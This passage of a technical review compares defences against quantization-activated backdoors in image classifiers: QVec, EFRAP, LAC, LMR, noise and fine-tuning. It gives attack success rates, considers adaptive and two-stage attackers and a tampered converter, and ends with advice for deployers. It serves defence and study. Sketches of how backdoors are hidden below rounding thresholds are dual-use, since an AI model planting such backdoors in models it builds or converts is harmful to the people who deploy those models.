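| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2, 8 bits | Hong | 46.8 / 97.5 | 47.2 / 1.8 | 48.5 / 1.5 | 47.5 / 0.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2, 4 bits | Repair | 32.6 / 98.2 | 19.5 / 38.6 | 20.4 / 36.7 | 31.0 / 12.9 |
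| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2, 4 bits | Hong | 18.6 / 90.2 | 29.6 / 2.4 | 31.5 / 1.3 | 36.0 / 1.5 |

QVec left the lowest attack success rate in five of the six 8-bit rows but in only one of the 4-bit rows. In four of the 4-bit rows, it left a rate of about 9% to 13%, so its results there are less consistent than Yang and colleagues claim. EFRAP and LAC both failed against the repair attack on the 4-bit MobileNetV2 for Tiny ImageNet, but few people would deploy that model because its accuracy is about 20%. EFRAP also failed on the 8-bit VGG-13 and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, which are not in the table. These failures matter more because both models were accurate enough to use. QVec left an attack success rate of at most 0.3% on those two models.

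QVec's figures may also be too favorable. The paper says the method needs no triggered images, but its algorithm picks the value of α with the lowest attack success rate among those that keep enough accuracy. A deployer can't measure that rate and would have to choose α by accuracy alone. When no value keeps enough accuracy, the algorithm falls back to the uncorrected model, as happened with the 4-bit ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet under a stricter limit of 98%.

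To test an attacker who knows about QVec, Yang and colleagues trained models with a few huge weights and activations, which make the quantization steps much wider. QVec reduced the attack success rate from 91.9% to 8.0% in an 8-bit ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and from 50.1% to 20.3% in the 4-bit version. But the attack had already cut the 8-bit model's accuracy from 90.2% to 61.2%, which is too low for any sensible buyer to accept.

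The threshold rule suggests a less destructive attack, in which a two-stage attacker keeps every rounding error below a quarter of a step. QVec would then change no integers for any α up to 1. It is an open question whether errors this small can still hide a backdoor at full precision.

### What if the backdoor is an ordinary one?

EFRAP and LAC copy the full-precision model, so they copy any backdoor that already works in it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, tested both on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. The attack success rate was 96.1% after EFRAP, 83.4% after LAC and 0.4% after their own method.

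Their method, LMR, first looks for the target class. It trains a copy of the network to get clean images wrong until its accuracy is close to chance, then picks the class that the copy still favors most. Next, it trains the original network on clean images until the target class's score is well below the best competing score on images of other classes. A trigger or a rounding error then has to shift the scores further to change the label. Finally, LMR removes the last-layer connections that changed most for the target class and briefly fine-tunes the network. It needs labeled images, but only about 1% of the data in the main tests.

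LMR is meant to handle ordinary backdoors as well as those that quantization or pruning activates. However, the three compression attacks it was tested on all come from Tian and colleagues, and plain fine-tuning removes their quantization backdoor in most of Li and colleagues' tests. The two-stage attack, which defeats fine-tuning, would be a harder test. Some of the newest removal work, such as *ReQOR* (2026), deals only with language models.

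### What a deployer can do now

The table lists what each method requires. All of them need the full-precision model.

| Method | Images | Labels | Standard converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | None | None | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 5% of the training set in the tests | Yes | Yes |
| QVec | A small validation set | Yes | Yes, run several times |
| LMR | About 1% | Yes | Yes |
| EFRAP | 1% | No | No, it chooses the rounding itself |
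| LAC | A small set | No | Yes, but the quantized model then needs special repair code |

A deployer who wants to use only a standard converter can add weak noise, fine-tune the model, or do both before conversion. Noise worked better against attacks that use a projection, and fine-tuning worked better against one-stage attacks. Combining them therefore makes sense, but the combination needs its own test because one could undo the benefit of the other. QVec requires only a short script that reads the quantized weights, subtracts part of the change caused by quantization, and converts the model again.

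In Li and colleagues' main tests, EFRAP worked against every attack at both bit widths. It was less reliable in Yang and colleagues' tests. EFRAP needs special code, which Li and colleagues have published for PyTorch. To use its result with another, standard converter, a deployer could multiply EFRAP's integers by their scales and store the products as the new full-precision weights. If the converter uses the same scales, it should then round each weight to the integer that EFRAP chose.

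Without the trigger, the deployer can't measure whether any of these methods worked. The deployer can also run a backdoor detector on the converted model, though detectors miss many of these backdoors.

None of these methods helps someone who downloads only a finished 8-bit file, because there is no full-precision model to repair or copy. They also don't protect against a tampered converter like QURA, which Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude. In that case, the deployer can convert the clean original again with a tool from a trusted source.
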